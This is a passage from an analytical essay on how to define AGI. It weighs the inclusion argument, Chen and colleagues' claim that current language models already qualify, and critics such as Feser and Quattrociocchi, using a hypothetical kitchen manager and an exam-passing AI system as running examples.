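Supporters also think modest definitions are safer, because if "AGI" always means something beyond current systems, people may not notice how quickly those systems are improving. But someone who hears that AGI has arrived, and then sees little change at work, may conclude that the warnings about AGI were exaggerated.

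### Whether AGI was supposed to be average

One reply is that "AGI" referred to a technology with enormous consequences, which average ability would not produce. For years, people read that AGI might transform the economy or kill everyone. Most people can't design computer chips or invent vaccines, so a machine no better than most people might not be able to either. On this view, neither the exam system nor a machine with the kitchen manager's abilities would be AGI. This doesn't imply that the manager lacks intelligence, because a term can mean something different from the sum of its parts, just as a blackboard can be green.

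*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the debate, supports this reading. It says that people often use "AGI" interchangeably with "superintelligence", and that the term makes them think of fictional androids such as C-3PO and Commander Data. Someone could therefore prove that a machine has general intelligence without showing that it is what people expected AGI to be.

The history of the term only partly supports this reply. Gubrud was worried about an arms race when he used the term in 1997, but an arms race doesn't require genius. An army that could make a million copies of a competent staff officer would alarm its rivals. Some of the best-known warnings about extinction, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, are explicitly about machines far more capable than people, so some of the fears that people associate with AGI are about superintelligence instead.

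### Working out something new

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that generality means being able to figure out how to do things you don't already know how to do, rather than already knowing how to do many things. For example, a cook who has memorised a hundred recipes may not know what to make when half the ingredients don't arrive.

The investment firm Sequoia has a similar definition, which Briggs rejects in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*. Sequoia calls AGI "the ability to figure things out", which it says takes some knowledge, the ability to reason about it, and repeated attempts until something works. Briggs replies that even a line drawn through points on a graph predicts a value for an input that nobody has tried. His example shows that handling one kind of novelty takes no intelligence. But the line can answer only one kind of question, and it can't figure out how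 to answer a different kind.

One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) said there were strong theoretical reasons to think that language models only fill gaps between examples they have seen. The commenter added that most human work, including science, does the same. Another replied that language has so many dimensions that almost any new input falls outside the earlier examples. It would be easier to give a system an unfamiliar job and see whether it learns to do it.

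The kitchen manager meets Byrnes's standard because she had to learn her job and still has to solve new problems. The exam system meets it only for problems it can finish in a day, because it starts again from nothing each morning. Both results seem right, and neither depends on which subjects the examiners chose.

Supporters of the inclusion argument also regard solving new problems as central to general intelligence. They object that Byrnes expects machines to do it at the level of a human genius. Most people can learn an unfamiliar job, but very few can found a new branch of science.

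### A median person with a month of training

Most people don't know the rules of chess, but it would be odd to drop chess from the requirements for AGI for that reason, because they could learn it. One proposal is to compare a machine with the median person after a month of training, on every task people do at a computer. In chess, that might mean a rating of about 1000, a beginner's level among tournament players. A refinement is to give the machine the same training, since neither it nor the person could know a company's confidential procedures in advance.

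This is a fairer comparison than one with people who have never tried the task. But the word "every" brings back the problem of pass rates, since far fewer than half of trained people would reach the median on all the tasks. Nobody could even take the whole test, because a month of training for each of, say, 1,000 tasks would take 83 years.

A tester could instead pick a few tasks at random, train the machine and a group of people for a month on each, and compare their average scores. About half of the people would reach the median whichever tasks the tester picked.

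Some people would call a system AGI if it could do more than half of all human jobs, reasoning that an average person could do an average number of them after training. Critics object that no individual could do that many. Others reply that a person could, given a few weeks to learn each job, because work such as running a till or assembling products is quick to learn. The number a person could learn also depends on how jobs are counted.

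Both sides could be right. Suppose two out of ten occupations employ 60 percent of workers and take a few weeks to learn, while the other eight take years. A newcomer could soon do the jobs that most workers have, but those jobs make up only a fifth of the occupations.

The kitchen manager has shown that she can learn a job, though a test limited to computer tasks would miss much of what she does well. The exam system might need no training for work it can already do. On an unfamiliar task, it would retain nothing from one day to the next, so a month of training would help it about as much as a day. A harness that saved good notes could change that.

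### The claim that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) used a form of the inclusion argument to conclude that current language models are AGI. Their *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, starts from the informal idea that general intelligence means being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They require strong performance across many domains but set no exact threshold. Instead, they rely on clear cases, such as a person, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't.

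Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, explains that its authors don't think general intelligence requires a system to be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or exceed human ability. Chen says that no individual human knows everything or solves every problem, so AGI shouldn't have to either.

The article sorts the evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires results such as a gold medal in an academic olympiad and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that failing the third can't disqualify a machine because almost every human fails it too.

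Chen and colleagues count the kitchen manager as generally intelligent without reaching the second tier, because they say we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. The exam system would probably count as well. They also answer critics who say that models learn too slowly. Someone who takes ten years to master chess, they argue, is just as good as someone who reached the same level in one, according to a reader's quotation in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on their article by the philosophy site Daily Nous.

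That is true of chess, but jobs keep requiring people to learn new things. An employee who needed ten years to learn each new procedure would not keep the job. The exam system would do worse than this employee, because its learning would not accumulate even over ten years.

A commenter on Leiter Reports accused Chen and colleagues of setting the bar low when it suited them. They excuse a machine from matching specialists in every field because no human can, even though the machine has far more data, memory and energy than any human. The commenter compared this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved flight. The complaint is fair if intelligence means doing a lot with few resources, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know what the machine can do.

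In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that high benchmark scores don't prove such competence. In one study they describe, language models' assessments of how reliable a news source was often matched people's. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

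By this standard, the kitchen manager would do better than the exam system because she can adapt to changes that take weeks to unfold. But one of the main definitions that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, by Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, measures how well an agent achieves goals across many environments. It sets no minimum score for AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues may be right about what the term originally emphasised, but that doesn't determine how much flexibility is enough.

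### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Chen and colleagues and many of their critics would accept that a person who fails an exam may still be generally intelligent. The philosopher Edward Feser gives one explanation in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He argues that intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. In his view, skill in mathematics, language or science follows from intelligence but is distinct from it, much as water's clarity follows from its chemical composition but is distinct from that composition. Immaturity or brain damage can block such skills in someone who is still intelligent.

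If he is right, the inclusion argument needs more than the fact that most people fail a test to show that the test measures something else. A test of reasoning can be sound even if many people fail it because they can't read the questions. But a commenter on Feser's blog points out that illness or injury can also stop someone from forming concepts or reasoning. So the fact that an ability can be blocked doesn't show whether it is part of intelligence or only follows from it.

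Feser objects that Chen and colleagues define intelligence so broadly that a mere simulation would qualify, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would include pyrite. He argues that computers respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, so better answers only improve the simulation. He compares computers to stage magicians, whose methods could never produce real magic, however convincing the tricks.

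If this argument works, no exam result could show that a machine is AGI, wherever the pass mark is set. But neurons also respond to physical signals, so Feser needs a further reason to think that people grasp meanings and machines can't. He leaves most of that case to his book *Immortal Souls*.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we don't need intelligence to explain what language models do, because we already know that they work by predicting pieces of text statistically. People are different, he says, because nobody fully understands how the human mind works. But if neuroscientists one day explained a person's behaviour completely, this reasoning would seem to give us grounds to stop calling that person intelligent.

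The philosopher Tim Maudlin says in the comments on Daily Nous that the same answer can be better evidence of intelligence when it comes from a person than from a machine. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that someone has been making convincing fakes. Similarly, a person who passes a hard exam can usually remember what happened yesterday. The AI system that passes the exam can't, so its score doesn't justify the same conclusions about its other abilities.

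An examiner can often test whether something has blocked an ability. If the kitchen manager is dyslexic, the examiner can read the questions aloud and see whether her score rises. A developer can give the exam system a way to keep notes. If it then learns a job over several weeks, it had lacked storage, not the ability to learn. If it takes plenty of notes but keeps making the same mistakes, it lacks more than storage.

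Another commenter on Daily Nous compares the memory gaps of language models to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that can leave people unable to form lasting new memories. He says such a deficit doesn't mean someone lacks general intelligence. That is a good reason not to deny that people with severe amnesia have general intelligence. But a test for AGI could still require memory, because the inclusion argument requires only that most people pass.

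### Whether "human" is precise enough

*The Relativity of AGI* rejects "human-level" as a definition partly because people differ so much in culture, education and access to tools. There is also no agreed list of tasks, way of combining scores or limit on resources. The paper proposes that any claim of AGI should specify all of these. In a simple case, a system's generality is then its average score, weighted by how common each type of task is:

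*G* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s* is the score on one type of task and *w* is that type's share of all tasks. Suppose the exam system scores 100 on tasks that need only today's information and 0 on tasks that depend on yesterday's lessons. The kitchen manager scores 50 on the first type and 90 on the second.

| Share of tasks that depend on yesterday's lessons | Exam system | Kitchen manager |
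|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 58 |
| 50% | 50 | 70 |
| 80% | 20 | 82 |

Which of them scores higher depends on the mix of tasks. The paper also describes a stricter measure, the score that a system reaches on at least a chosen share of tasks. If that share is 90 percent, the exam system scores 0 and the kitchen manager 50 in all three rows.

This is a strong argument for specifying the tasks, but a weaker one for giving up comparisons with people. A tester can also specify which people to compare against, as the OECD does in its Survey of Adult Skills.

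*The Relativity of AGI* also argues that people aren't truly general, because they are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and fail at others, such as very large sums. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, says there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Chen and colleagues call this view coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Gopnik is probably right if general intelligence means the ability to learn anything equally well, but the inclusion argument requires only the breadth that ordinary people have.

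Even then, it matters who chooses the comparison. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects to the claim that current AI outperforms "a well-educated adult" because it suggests a demanding standard but relies on a lenient measure. The exam system, for example, outperforms a well-educated adult on every exam, yet it would score zero for storing memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, which is supposed to define what matching such an adult involves.

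The paper recommends asking who wrote a standard, who gains from it, who checks the results and who can change it, but it doesn't treat a standard as false just because its author benefits from the result. Sceptics can also pick a convenient comparison by switching from the average adult to the best specialist whenever a machine improves. Both sides would have less room to do this if they chose a reference population before seeing the results and kept it for every ability.

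### Separate milestones

Cotra's alternative to AGI, a self-sufficient AI population, is much more concrete. In Planned Obsolescence, she says it would need robots to maintain power plants, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make new chips. She gives this much detail because people interpret phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" very differently.

Cotra's milestone would still have borderline cases. She expects a period in which AI systems and robots do most of this work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are still needed. The milestone also depends on what companies let AI do, since a system capable of running a power plant doesn't count if people still run the plant. She considers this an advantage, because she expects companies to automate such work soon after they can.

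The kitchen manager and the exam system would both fall far short of this milestone. It is not a test of the manager's intelligence, because no single person could keep a chip industry running. An AI's performance on it should be compared with that of humanity as a whole.

An employer could choose a much more ordinary milestone, such as learning an unfamiliar job within a month and still doing it well a year later. Many working adults, including kitchen managers, have probably done this. An AI system that passes exams but can't retain what it learns from one day to the next would not reach this milestone.
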